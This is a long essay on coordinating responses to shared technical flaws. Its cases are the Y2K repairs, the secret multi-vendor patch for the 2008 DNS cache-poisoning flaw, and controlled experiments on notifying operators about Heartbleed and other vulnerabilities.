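In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world set out to fix the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, in their most important computer systems by the same date. Nobody was waiting to exploit the fault, so the people who understood it could tell everyone else exactly what was wrong. Even so, the repairs took several years, two Acts of Congress and a great deal of money, and economists still argue about whether the money was well spent.

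### The fault and the deadline

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was very expensive. They expected newer programs to replace theirs long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999. Many of the old programs were still running.

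Suppose a pension office's program calculates ages by subtracting a two-digit year of birth from a two-digit current year. For a woman born in 1934, it calculates 99 − 34 = 65 in 1999 and pays her pension. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 34 = −34. Depending on how the programmer wrote the next line, the program might stop, refuse her the pension, or drop the minus sign and treat her as 34. If it sends the result to her bank, the bank's records are wrong too.

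One repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file that held a date and every program that read the file. Windowing, which was cheaper, kept the two digits and added a pivot year. With a pivot of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. But the same committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), warned of trouble between organisations that exchange two-digit dates and use different pivots. If a pension office's pivot is 30 and its bank's is 40, the office's programs read 35 as 1935 and the bank's read it as 2035, so payments go wrong even though both organisations have repaired their own programs.

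Nobody could move the deadline, and large organisations needed years to meet it. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US effort, said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K* (2000) that federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999. The big banks also worked for several years, because each had millions of lines of code to check. Some programs needed repair well before 2000 because they handled future dates, such as the date of the final payment on a five-year loan.

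### How boards learned that other boards knew

People who worked with computers had been discussing the date problem since the 1980s (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*), but politicians took little notice until the late 1990s. In the United States, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study from Congress's researchers in 1996, and a House subcommittee held the first hearing that April. The economist Ed Yardeni put the danger in terms investors would notice, making his case in *Y2K Book* (1998) under the heading "Recession Odds Are Rising".

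The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put Y2K on its list of high-risk problems in February 1997. Its guide for agencies, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, divided the work into five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn of the problem and put someone in charge.
2. Assessment: the agency lists its systems and decides which ones it can't do without.
3. Renovation: programmers repair or replace those systems.
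4. Validation: testers check them, alone and then together with the systems they exchange data with.
5. Implementation: the agency puts the repaired systems into daily use.

The phases let auditors ask how many systems had reached each one, so an agency could no longer answer that it was working on the problem. Agencies reported to the White House budget office every quarter from May 1997, and the House subcommittee gave them grades. The Department of Energy said that the grades got its senior managers' attention, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). By the budget office's count, the share of critical federal systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999.

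Company boards had no such auditor. The closest equivalent was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market and decides what listed companies must tell investors. In October 1997, its staff advised companies that the existing rules covered Y2K. The SEC told companies to avoid boilerplate and to describe what would happen if their customers and suppliers were not ready. To do that, a company had to ask them about their preparations, and many sent their suppliers questionnaires.

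Companies' early disclosures about the problem were poor. In June 1998 the SEC reviewed the reports of just over 1,000 companies and found that 56% were still assessing their systems and 30% of the reports did not mention the year 2000, according to ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998). The Commission issued stricter instructions that summer because it believed that almost every company would have to address the problem, according to FindLaw's *SEC Issues Formal Guidance on Year 2000 Disclosures*. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, then wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies. Brokers had to file a special form on their progress, and the SEC acted against those that didn't.

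Because the disclosure rule was public, each board knew that every other listed company had to answer the same questions, and it could read their answers in the filings. Confidential letters to chief executives could have conveyed the same facts, but not this knowledge of what other companies had been asked and had answered. Industries also began to publish reports on one another. Telephone companies assessed the power companies they depended on, banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power industry looked at both. The filings and reports made the problem close to common knowledge, at least among large firms, but this happened late. In February 1999 the Senate committee complained that many boards still regarded Y2K as a technical matter that did not need their attention.

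President Clinton had created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion a year earlier, with Koskinen in charge. Koskinen said in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he might have been the only person willing to take the job. The council had little power over private companies. It set up more than 25 working groups, each led by a federal agency and covering one part of the economy. It also worked through more than 250 organisations, many of them trade associations, because a small electricity distributor, for example, was more likely to listen to its own association than to the White House.

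The foreign effort started later. In December 1998 about 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations, and Koskinen estimated that perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. In February 1999 the UN and the World Bank set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries about every ten days. More than 170 countries came to a second UN meeting in June, and nearly all had begun serious work. The approaching date must also have helped.

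The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) attributed the unusual degree of cooperation to a threat that every country shared and to countries' dependence on one another. A country that repaired its own systems gained little if the neighbour that supplied its gas or electricity did not. Part of the problem was therefore a coordination game, and a public meeting let each country see that the others had attended.

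### The 1998 Act and the fear of speaking

Legal concerns hindered the supplier questionnaires. A supplier could be sued if it said its products would work and they then failed, and admitting a fault gave customers evidence to use against it. Competitors also worried that pooling their test results could be treated as collusion under antitrust law. So companies said as little as possible, even though sharing what they knew could have saved one another months of testing.

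Congress addressed this in the U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which became law on 19 October 1998. It changed four things:

- If a company labelled a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", people suing it could not use the statement to prove that what it said was true. An admission that the billing system wasn't ready could not serve as proof that it wasn't.
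- Anyone who sued over a false statement had to show, with stronger evidence than civil courts usually ask for, that the speaker had lied, meant to mislead or been reckless. A company could pass on a supplier's answer safely if it named the supplier and said that it had not checked.
- Until July 2001, competitors could cooperate on Y2K repairs without breaching antitrust law, provided they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.
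- Federal agencies could collect information in confidence. They could not pass it to others without the provider's consent, and nobody could use it in a civil suit.

The Act did not protect fraud or statements in SEC filings, and it did not limit regulators' powers. Companies therefore stayed fully liable for what they had to tell investors, but they could voluntarily share information with suppliers and rivals at much less legal risk.

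The President's Council reported that several large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones. Electricity industry leaders began holding regional conferences where local distributors heard about known faults and fixes. These accounts come from people who had wanted the law, and nobody measured how much companies would have shared without it. The law also came with little more than fourteen months left before 2000. A second law, in July 1999, aimed to discourage frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures.

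### The securities industry's joint test

A brokerage firm could set its own computers to January 2000 and see whether they worked. But that test could not show whether its orders would reach the stock exchange, or whether the computers of the clearing agencies that settle trades could read its dates. To test those connections, the brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies all had to move their clocks forward together.

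In March and April 1999 the Securities Industry Association ran such a test for the US markets. Almost 400 brokers, mutual funds and service companies took part, along with the exchanges, Nasdaq, the clearing agencies and the central securities depository. The test cost more than $100 million, according to the SEC (1999). In a smaller trial in 1998, some computers did not recognise the test symbols and some orders went to the wrong exchange, CBS News reported.

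Over six weekends, the firms set their systems to 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then to 3 January 2000, the first trading day of the new year. They entered made-up trades in shares, bonds, options and funds. American share trades then took three business days to settle, so a trade on 29 December would settle on 3 January, after the date change. The organisers had worked out the expected results of each step in advance, 259,654 in all according to the Journal of Accountancy, and compared the firms' results with them.

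More than 97% of the test transactions came out as expected. The SEC counted four Y2K errors, and ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) reported that they affected 0.02% of transactions, or about 50. In some cases a report showed 1900 instead of 2000. Up to 7,800 other results were wrong for reasons unrelated to Y2K, which suggests that the date change was by then a smaller problem than running the test itself.

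The test also gave brokers evidence of each other's readiness. After April 1999 a broker did not have to trust a rival's filing, because the two firms' computers had just exchanged January trades. The organisers had left out foreign firms and markets, so the test provided no such evidence about them, and many American analysts were more worried about readiness abroad.

### What it cost and what failed

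The US government spent about $8.5 billion on the problem. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* had recorded an early estimate of $2.3 billion. The Commerce Department put the total for American government and business at about $100 billion. Koskinen guessed that this was nearly half of what the world had spent, which would make the world total a little over $200 billion. Other estimates of the world total were $320 billion and $500 billion. Some of the money would have been spent on new computers anyway. Koskinen estimated that agencies replaced 20% to 25% of old federal systems instead of repairing them.

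Very little broke in January 2000. The Senate committee compiled a long list of failures, mostly from news reports, but could not confirm that the date change had caused each one.

| What failed | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station for a US spy satellite system | Reduced intelligence work until 3 January | GAO |
| Warnings of sudden wind shifts at eight US sites | No warnings for about two hours, in good enough weather to do no harm | GAO |
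| Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people | At least 50,475 claims arrived dated 1900 or 2099 | GAO |
| Godiva's New York chocolate shop | Cash registers and other systems down for up to three hours | Senate committee |
| A nuclear power plant in Ukraine | 45% less electricity | Senate committee |

Several of the American failures happened to people who had not installed an available repair. Merchants who had skipped a free upgrade from the payments firm CyberCash charged some customers twice. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. Some repairs caused new problems. A telephone company in Milwaukee had to reprint the government pages of its directory because its Y2K update filled them with errors.

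The list is certainly incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their mistakes. 32 countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, including Australia, Britain and Germany, although reliable news services had found problems there.

### Whether the money was needed

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks that most of the spending was wasted. His main evidence is that places that prepared little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The country repaired only critical systems, and less thoroughly than most Y2K campaigners wanted, but had no serious failures. Small firms and schools in the English-speaking countries also did little and reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin argues that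 most organisations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that had to run without interruption, and fixed anything else when it broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

He adds that the evidence for this was easy to see by mid-1999. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year, and no critical system had failed. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of all failures to come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since there were no critical failures in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

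A weakness of this argument is that many of the systems that got through 1999 had been under repair for years, so their success is little evidence of how unrepaired systems would have done. The federal government had also already set its agencies a March 1999 deadline, so the advice to stop would have come too late to save most of the money and could at best have helped those who spent late.

The usual reply to the Italian example is that latecomers benefited from other people's work, which the International Y2K Cooperation Center called "leapfrogging". Koskinen's favourite case was the lift. Engineers first feared that lifts contained chips that would stop on 1 January, but about a year of testing showed that they didn't, and after that nobody had to worry about them. Testing also changed the outlook for embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery. In late 1998 experts predicted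 that 2% to 3% of them would fail, and by the end of 1999 the estimate was 0.001%. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and a few pennies by the end, because programmers had written good tools to do it.

Quiggin answers that if borrowing worked for Italy, Australia should have done it too. That seems right for lifts and chips. A medium-sized country could have waited for the Americans to test them and then read the results, just as an operator can leave others to patch against a worm. But not everyone could borrow, and somebody had to test first. A large bank ran its own programs, so no other bank had found their faults or written the repairs. Koskinen said that if the big banks had waited until early 1999, they would never have finished.

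Waiting for a failure is also much less harmful for some organizations than for others. A small trucking firm in Portland, Oregon, lost access to its accounts in January because it had not upgraded its accounting software, and it needed only to install the upgrade. If a big payroll office's programs had failed, its programmers would have had to search many of them at once while the staff went unpaid. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped without repairs, and that it could not have paid its employees. That figure comes from Koskinen, who had an obvious interest in it, but such failures are the ordinary result when a program calculates a negative age or a loan appears to have ended a century ago.

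Quiggin also argues that few people objected because a manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure. Proposing to repair everything carried no risk for the manager, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Koskinen agreed about the pressure, though he thought it reasonable. After a major failure, he said, "Look how much money I saved" would not have been an acceptable answer. So a public warning can move boards to act because they fear looking careless, whether or not the repairs are worth the cost.

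Quiggin thinks that lawsuits made this pressure strongest in the English-speaking countries, and that only those countries reacted on a large scale. The Cooperation Center's figures suggest that some other countries did too. Its index of Y2K spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

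The two camps agree more than they seem to, because Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repairing in advance. They disagree about how much of the spending went on other things, and no government tried to find out. Australia's report on its estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin noted that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious research that might have persuaded them to. The available evidence suggests that large organisations were right to repair the financial programs they had written themselves, that the fear about chips was far too great, and that most small firms lost little by waiting.

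### What carries over to an attack

The deadline was certain, so everyone could plan backwards from 1 January 2000. GAO's phases worked because each had to end in time for the next one. When the date of a shock is uncertain, a firm that prepares early may pay for years before anything happens, and a firm that delays can always hope that the shock is another year away. Regulators can set deadlines, as governments did for patches in 2026, but boards know that regulators can extend them, which nobody could do with the year 2000 deadline.

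It was sensible to repair power stations and banks first and leave the rest until later, because no attacker was looking for the unrepaired systems. An attacker will look for whatever nobody has repaired, and may use a small supplier to get into a large customer. Fix on failure also works less well against an attacker. Godiva had its shop running again within hours, but if thieves copy a hospital's patient records, no repair can undo that.

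The securities industry's test stayed valid because the date problem would be the same on 3 January 2000 as in rehearsal. An attacker can change methods after a test, or study the test to find out what it missed. Joint exercises to prepare for attacks can still show whether firms can reach one another in an emergency and restart their systems in the right order.

Organisations could publish which products failed and how to fix them without helping an attacker. The US Food and Drug Administration ran a public website on the readiness of medical equipment, which received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. A similar list of hospital devices that attackers could break into would help them choose targets. Publicity about Y2K also carried some risk. Officials feared that frightened people would empty their bank accounts or hoard medicines, and at least one bank did run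 out of cash and close for a day. Koskinen's council tried to prevent panic by releasing detailed figures, and the Cooperation Center found that vague reassurance from governments did not work.

The repairs also gave real attackers an opportunity, because organisations let many outside contractors into systems that only trusted staff had used before. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for giving foreign nationals access to air-safety systems. Neither GAO nor the Senate committee could say whether anyone had abused this access.

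The legal remedy carries over best, because a company that admits a security weakness fears the same lawsuits. In June 2000 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a proposed Cyber Security Information Act, which borrowed much from the 1998 law. When there are attackers, that law's provision for agencies to collect answers in confidence matters more than its protection of public statements. By then the financial and telecommunications industries had set up centres where companies could share information about threats and vulnerabilities with the government and one another.

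## The 2008 DNS flaw: a secret meeting and a simultaneous release

On 8 July 2008, most of the vendors whose software looks up Internet addresses released patches for the same flaw, which they had kept secret for more than three months. Even then, they told the public only that the danger was serious and that everyone should install the patch. Unlike Y2K campaigners, they could not fully explain the problem without telling attackers how to exploit it.

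### How forged answers got in

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's Internet provider or employer. The resolver asks other servers until it reaches the one responsible for example.com, then stores the answer in a cache for a set period called the "time to live". If an attacker plants a false address in the cache, everyone who uses that resolver goes to the attacker's computer instead of the real site. The attacker can also divert their email, including password-reset messages from websites.

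The resolver puts a random 16-bit transaction number in each question and accepts the first reply that carries the same number. An attacker must guess the right one of 65,536 possible numbers before the real reply arrives. That takes 32,768 attempts on average, according to CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The time to live made this much harder, because after a failed attempt the resolver stored the real answer and the attacker might have to wait a day to try again.

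Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could make the resolver look up names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver had no cached answers for these names, so each one gave the attacker a new race. The winning forgery could also carry a false address for the real site, which the resolver accepted. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

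The patch gave the forger a second number to guess. Each question leaves the resolver through a numbered port, and the reply has to come back to the same port. Most resolvers had picked one port when they started and kept it, so attackers could find out which it was. Patched resolvers picked a port at random for each question. With 32,768 possible ports, the two numbers have 65,536 × 32,768 combinations, or about 2.1 billion. *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008) gave this as the upper figure, and about 164 million for software that used fewer ports. ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008) warned that the only full solution was DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS answers cryptographically. Introducing DNSSEC would have taken years, longer than the months the vendors had.

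### Sixteen people in one room

According to *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008), Kaminsky found the flaw in January 2008. He took it to Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the nonprofit that develops BIND, the most widely used DNS software. Vixie told him never to repeat it over a cell phone. CERT/CC learned of the flaw on 19 March, according to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a review of the case by a CERT staff member. Vixie then asked DNS engineers to come to Microsoft's offices near Seattle, and some flew in from Europe without knowing why.

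On 31 March, 16 people from Microsoft, Cisco and the main DNS software projects watched Kaminsky take over a resolver in under ten seconds. They had no fix yet, and he told them he would describe the flaw on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They agreed to fix the flaw with random ports and to release the patches together on 8 July, which would give operators about four weeks to install them before his talk.

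Meeting in person suited the problem because each vendor needed to be confident that the others would wait until 8 July. Everyone in the room heard the others agree to that date, so the plan became common knowledge.

In CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game*, Vixie explained that he kept the group small because a few large vendors could protect most users, and because he and Kaminsky knew its members personally. CERT/CC later expanded the group to about 150 vendors. It first sent a survey, without details of the flaw, to find out which vendors wrote their own DNS software, then sent a technical message and a timetable. It notified Hewlett-Packard on 21 April, Apple on 5 May and the Linux distribution Gentoo on 6 June.

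The flaw stayed secret for the fourteen weeks between the meeting and the release. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun, Red Hat, Ubuntu, ISC and others published together on 8 July, but some vendors were late, including Apple, whose response is dated 1 August in CERT/CC's note. Ten years later, the embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre also left many vendors out.

### A patch that gave little away

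Unlike an ordinary patch, the switch to random ports did not show attackers where to look, because it changed how resolvers sent every query and left the step Kaminsky had abused unchanged. Comparing the old and new programs revealed only that replies had been too easy to guess, which specialists already knew. Bellovin (2008) pointed out in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that Vixie himself had described that weakness in 1995. The programmer Daniel J. Bernstein had recommended random ports years before the 2008 patch.

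Kaminsky wrote in CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration* that the vendors chose this design "to provide no information". It also covered more than his own method, since he counted about 15 ways to run the attack. He rejected a proposed one-character patch that would have made resolvers keep a site's server details longer. A site that changed its servers could then have been unreachable for up to 95 hours, and he thought no operator would install a patch with that risk. By contrast, operators could see at once when random ports caused trouble.

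The patch did little to hide the flaw from experts. Kaminsky later said that the first outsider to work it out needed about two days, and that nobody should claim again that a bug can't be reverse engineered. That person evidently kept quiet, because the details stayed off the public Internet until 21 July. The patch made the flaw harder to find for people with ordinary skills, but secrecy depended on the goodwill of the experts who could find it.

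### Asking operators to patch on trust

Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw for about thirty days. He offered to share the stage with anyone who worked it out and told him privately. He admitted that he also wanted to save the reveal for his Las Vegas talk. The government's public alert (US-CERT, 2008) warned that attackers could reliably plant false answers in most current DNS software. It recommended random ports but did not describe the new method.

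Network operators were unsure how seriously to take this. Donelan (2008), in *DNS vulnerability CVE-2008-1447/VU#800113*, asked whether it was a "red alert" or business as usual. *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Gilmore, 2008) quotes an exchange from another list in which someone asked "What is really new?" and was told to "Trust the story". An administrator protested that people who advise management "cannot tell our executives 'trust Dan.'" Vixie replied on the Dailydave mailing list that releasing full details on the first day would have put the attack into circulation before anyone could patch, and that a group of DNS experts was vouching for Kaminsky.

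The researcher Thomas Ptacek sent the same list a stronger objection from an Internet security executive at a global bank. The executive argued that the people who had built the faulty system should not be the only ones to decide how to repair it. Some DNS systems had no patch. The patch was also risky, since almost everything an organisation does online depends on DNS. In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Kaminsky on the net-shaking DNS bug* (2008), Kaminsky acknowledged that Verizon Business had called the patch the greatest short-term danger. Operators who didn't know how bad the flaw was couldn't weigh it against the risk of patching.

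Ptacek, of the firm Matasano Security, had publicly doubted that the announcement contained anything new. Another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, thought it looked like promotion for the Black Hat talk. On 9 July, Kaminsky explained the flaw in a conference call to both of them and to Rich Mogull, the founder of the security firm Securosis, and they promised to say nothing until August. Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) recorded that Ptacek then told his readers to patch, adding, "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong."

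His change of mind was credible because he had been a critic and had no product to defend. Operators still had to trust someone's word. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it, would remove that need. The call also revealed the secret to three more people.

### The leak and the first attacks

On 21 July, thirteen days after the patch, a German researcher known as Halvar Flake published a nearly correct guess at the flaw, arguing that open speculation would help people understand the danger. Matasano's website then carried a full explanation, which Ptacek had written to publish alongside Kaminsky's talk. Ptacek said its publication was an accident and quickly took it down, but others had already copied it.

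Working exploits were public by 23 July, when Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, included one. About a week later an attacker poisoned an AT&T resolver in Texas and sent customers trying to reach Google to a copy of its home page that secretly clicked on advertisements. One of the people affected had written the first exploit, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators. That timeline dates Kaminsky's talk to 7 August, but Jackson (2008) reported from the conference in *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* that he spoke on Wednesday, 6 August.

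Nobody knows how many attacks followed, because a forged entry disappears when its time to live runs out. *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* (Kaminsky, 2009) cited Georgia Tech researchers who had detected poisoning on 1% to 3% of the unpatched servers they monitored.

### How quickly operators patched

Random ports were visible from outside, so several people could measure how fast operators installed the patch. Kaminsky put a checker on his website and counted how many visitors failed it. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reported the results. In Austria, Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, used the logs of a server that answers queries for .at names and counted a resolver as unpatched if it always asked from the same port. About 15% of Austrian resolvers already used random ports before the announcement. Lendl then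 extended the count to 27 July. Faber used traffic shared by network operators to measure home users' machines and organisations' servers separately.

| Measurement | Earlier share vulnerable | Later share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky's checker | 86%, 8 to 13 July | 52%, by 24 July |
| Austria, busy resolvers | 66%, 21 July | 62%, 27 July |
| Austria, weighted by number of questions | 50%, 21 July | 42%, 27 July |
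| Faber, home users | 70% at the start | 47% after the first weekend |
| Faber, organisations' servers | 62% at the start | 25% after a month |

The checker's results are the most favorable, probably because people who test their own systems are more likely to fix them. The Austrian figures may slightly understate patching, since a resolver had to appear patched for more than one day before it was counted. *List of vulnerable DNS resolvers* (Provos, 2008), a message from a Google engineer to network operators on 22 July, put the share of all resolvers with fixed or easily predicted ports at about 70%.

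The leak doesn't seem to have sped up patching in Austria. In the thirteen days between the patch and the leak, operators patched 15% of the busy resolvers, a little over one percentage point a day. In the six days after the leak they patched another 5%, slightly less than one point a day. Faber's organisations also improved at a steady 8 points a week after the first week. Kaminsky had hoped that administrators who couldn't get resources for an unexplained bug would get them after the leak, and no doubt some did. But if secrecy had held most operators back, patching should have sped up noticeably once it ended.

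By 6 August, Internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers, 42% of the total, according to CircleID's *Day 30*. Kaminsky had expected operators to patch half of all servers within a year, but he estimated that they had patched about 66% within a month. Four months after the release, more than 10% of servers, or about 1.3 million, were still unpatched, according to a study described in *One in ten DNS servers still vulnerable to poisoning*. Infoblox, which sells DNS equipment, paid for that study.

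### Who was slow, and why

Large Internet providers did comparatively well, but their size also made patching harder. Level 3, whose public resolvers many people used, was still failing tests a week after the release because it had to update a large network in stages. Nominum, whose software served 150 million broadband customers, had to change how its servers worked without the usual testing, because wider testing would have meant telling more people about the flaw.

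Companies with their own resolvers often had to change other equipment before the patch took effect. Many firewalls and routers rewrite port numbers on outgoing traffic, and they replaced the new random ports with predictable ones. Faber estimated that this affected 5% to 10% of machines. Other firewalls blocked the new ports. One engineer on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2008) had customers who were desperate to upgrade but sat behind three layers of equipment that allowed outgoing DNS queries only from port 53. The vendors had agreed on a fix for DNS software, but firewall makers had not prepared for it.

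Others needed time. Monnerie (2008) wrote in *Statistics from Austria, updated 2008/08/18* that his firm took nearly two weeks to install and test its new resolvers, and that other firms might have staff away on holiday. Home routers were the worst case. Their makers told Vixie that the effort was hopeless because nobody ever installed their updates, but that they would try.

### Whether the secrecy was worth it

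The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The DNS Vulnerability* (Schneier on Security) that too many people had known the secret for it to last, and that criminals had undoubtedly learned it before the public did. The little evidence available suggests that criminals had not. Faber followed several underground chat channels, where the only reaction he reported to the July announcement was "haha nice". Links to the leaked explanation appeared there on 22 July, after it was public. This evidence is weak, because criminals who did know had every reason not to discuss it.

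The long private phase probably did little harm and achieved a great deal. A public draft on making DNS harder to forge had been available since January 2007, as Hoffman (2008) noted in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, but most vendors had still not adopted random ports. He concluded that the credit Kaminsky deserved was for getting the problem fixed. Unlike the public draft, the meeting gave vendors a date and a reason to think that their rivals were about to act.

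The case for hiding the details after 8 July is weaker. Faber thought the planned thirty days would have been enough, and that the leak let attacks begin before operators had finished patching. The extra two weeks of silence would have helped most of those who patched in late July and early August. But by his figures, patching had largely stopped after a month with a quarter of organisations' servers still vulnerable, so a longer silence would have done little to protect them.

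## Getting operators to install a patch: Heartbleed, WannaCry and BlueKeep

The DNS vendors released their patches together in 2008, yet a month later a quarter of organisations' servers still lacked them. Reaching operators is a separate task from reaching vendors. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) uses "disclosure" for telling a vendor about a new flaw and "notification" for telling operators that a known flaw is still on their machines. A notifier may have to find thousands of strangers and persuade them that the message isn't a fraud. Researchers have run controlled experiments on notification since 2014, so there is better evidence about private notices than about public warnings.

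### Heartbleed and its publicity

On 7 April 2014 the small team behind OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections, released a patch for a flaw called Heartbleed. Heartbleed resembled the flaw in the invented file-unpacking code. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker who sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret encryption key.

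In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. Google had found the flaw on 21 March, patched its own servers and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently the next day. The OpenSSL team made the flaw public once it learned that two groups had found it. Red Hat and Debian had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu and Cisco had none.

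Codenomicon named the flaw Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website, and newspapers around the world covered it. A Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults, reported in Phys.org's *Survey* (2014), found that 39% had changed passwords or closed accounts within about three weeks. Even so, 36% of the Internet users polled had not heard of Heartbleed.

All but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched Heartbleed within a day, and the rest followed within two. Durumeric's team saw the first attempted attack on the networks it monitored about 21 hours after publication. Among the million most popular sites, the share of encrypted sites still vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, but nearly all of that drop came in the first two weeks.

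Operators were much worse at replacing their keys and certificates than at patching. Security experts advised doing both, because an attacker might already have copied a site's secret key. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched a month later, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

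### The Heartbleed experiment

Since patching had stalled, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to operators who still had vulnerable machines. Their scan of the Internet on 24 April found 588,686 of them. They left out embedded devices such as printers and cameras, because owners probably had no way to patch many of these yet. For the rest, they looked up the "abuse" address, which a network publishes so that outsiders can report spam or attacks. They found 4,648 contacts and randomly split them in half.

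On 28 April the researchers sent each contact in the first half an email with a list of its vulnerable machines, an explanation of the flaw and a link to a repair guide. They sent the same email to the other half on 7 May. In the meantime they scanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as patching once it had fixed at least one machine on its list.

| Time after the first emails | Contacts with an email | Contacts still waiting for one |
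|---|---|---|
| One day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the share of contacts that had begun to patch was 47% higher among those emailed than among those not yet emailed, a gap of nearly 13 percentage points. The early emails went to a randomly chosen half, so they almost certainly caused the gap. The second half caught up after receiving its emails, and both halves levelled off at about 57%. The notice clearly made operators patch sooner, but the experiment can't show whether it made more of them patch in the end, because everyone had been notified after 7 May.

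The replies help explain why the emails worked. All 17 operators who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and said they had done some repairs before the email arrived. The machines still vulnerable were usually ones that their own scans had missed or that somebody else controlled, so these operators needed the email's list of vulnerable machines. Most contacts never replied, but 59% of those had patched something within three weeks.

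### Which messages and channels work

Several of the same researchers then varied the notice itself. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, chose three problems that had received much less publicity than Heartbleed:

- industrial control systems that anyone on the Internet could reach
- machines whose firewalls guarded their older type of Internet address but not their newer one
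- "amplifiers", which are servers that attackers can trick into flooding a victim with traffic

The researchers randomly assigned contacts to receive a short email, a short email with a link, a detailed email, or no email at first. For other contacts, they sent the information to the country's national computer emergency team or to US-CERT, the American team, and asked the team to pass it on.

Detailed emails sent straight to the network's own contact worked best. After two weeks, three times as many contacts had acted on the control systems as in the group that got no notice, and 2.4 times as many had acted on the firewalls. Even in the best group, though, only 18% had acted. For the firewalls, 9.8% of contacts had acted two days after a detailed email, compared with 3.1% when the researchers went through national teams and 1.4% when they went through US-CERT. Going through US-CERT worked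 no better than sending nothing, and the researchers suspected that it had not forwarded the information.

Reminders sent a month later had no effect. Translating the email into German or Dutch lowered the response, perhaps because a message in German from an American university looked like fraud. The effect of a notice also wore off quickly. From the fifth day, notified operators with misconfigured firewalls were fixing them no faster than operators who had received no notice.

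Notices did not get more amplifiers fixed. Li and colleagues thought this was because the operators had already ignored earlier notification campaigns. Another likely reason is that an amplifier mostly harms other people, so its owner gains little by fixing it.

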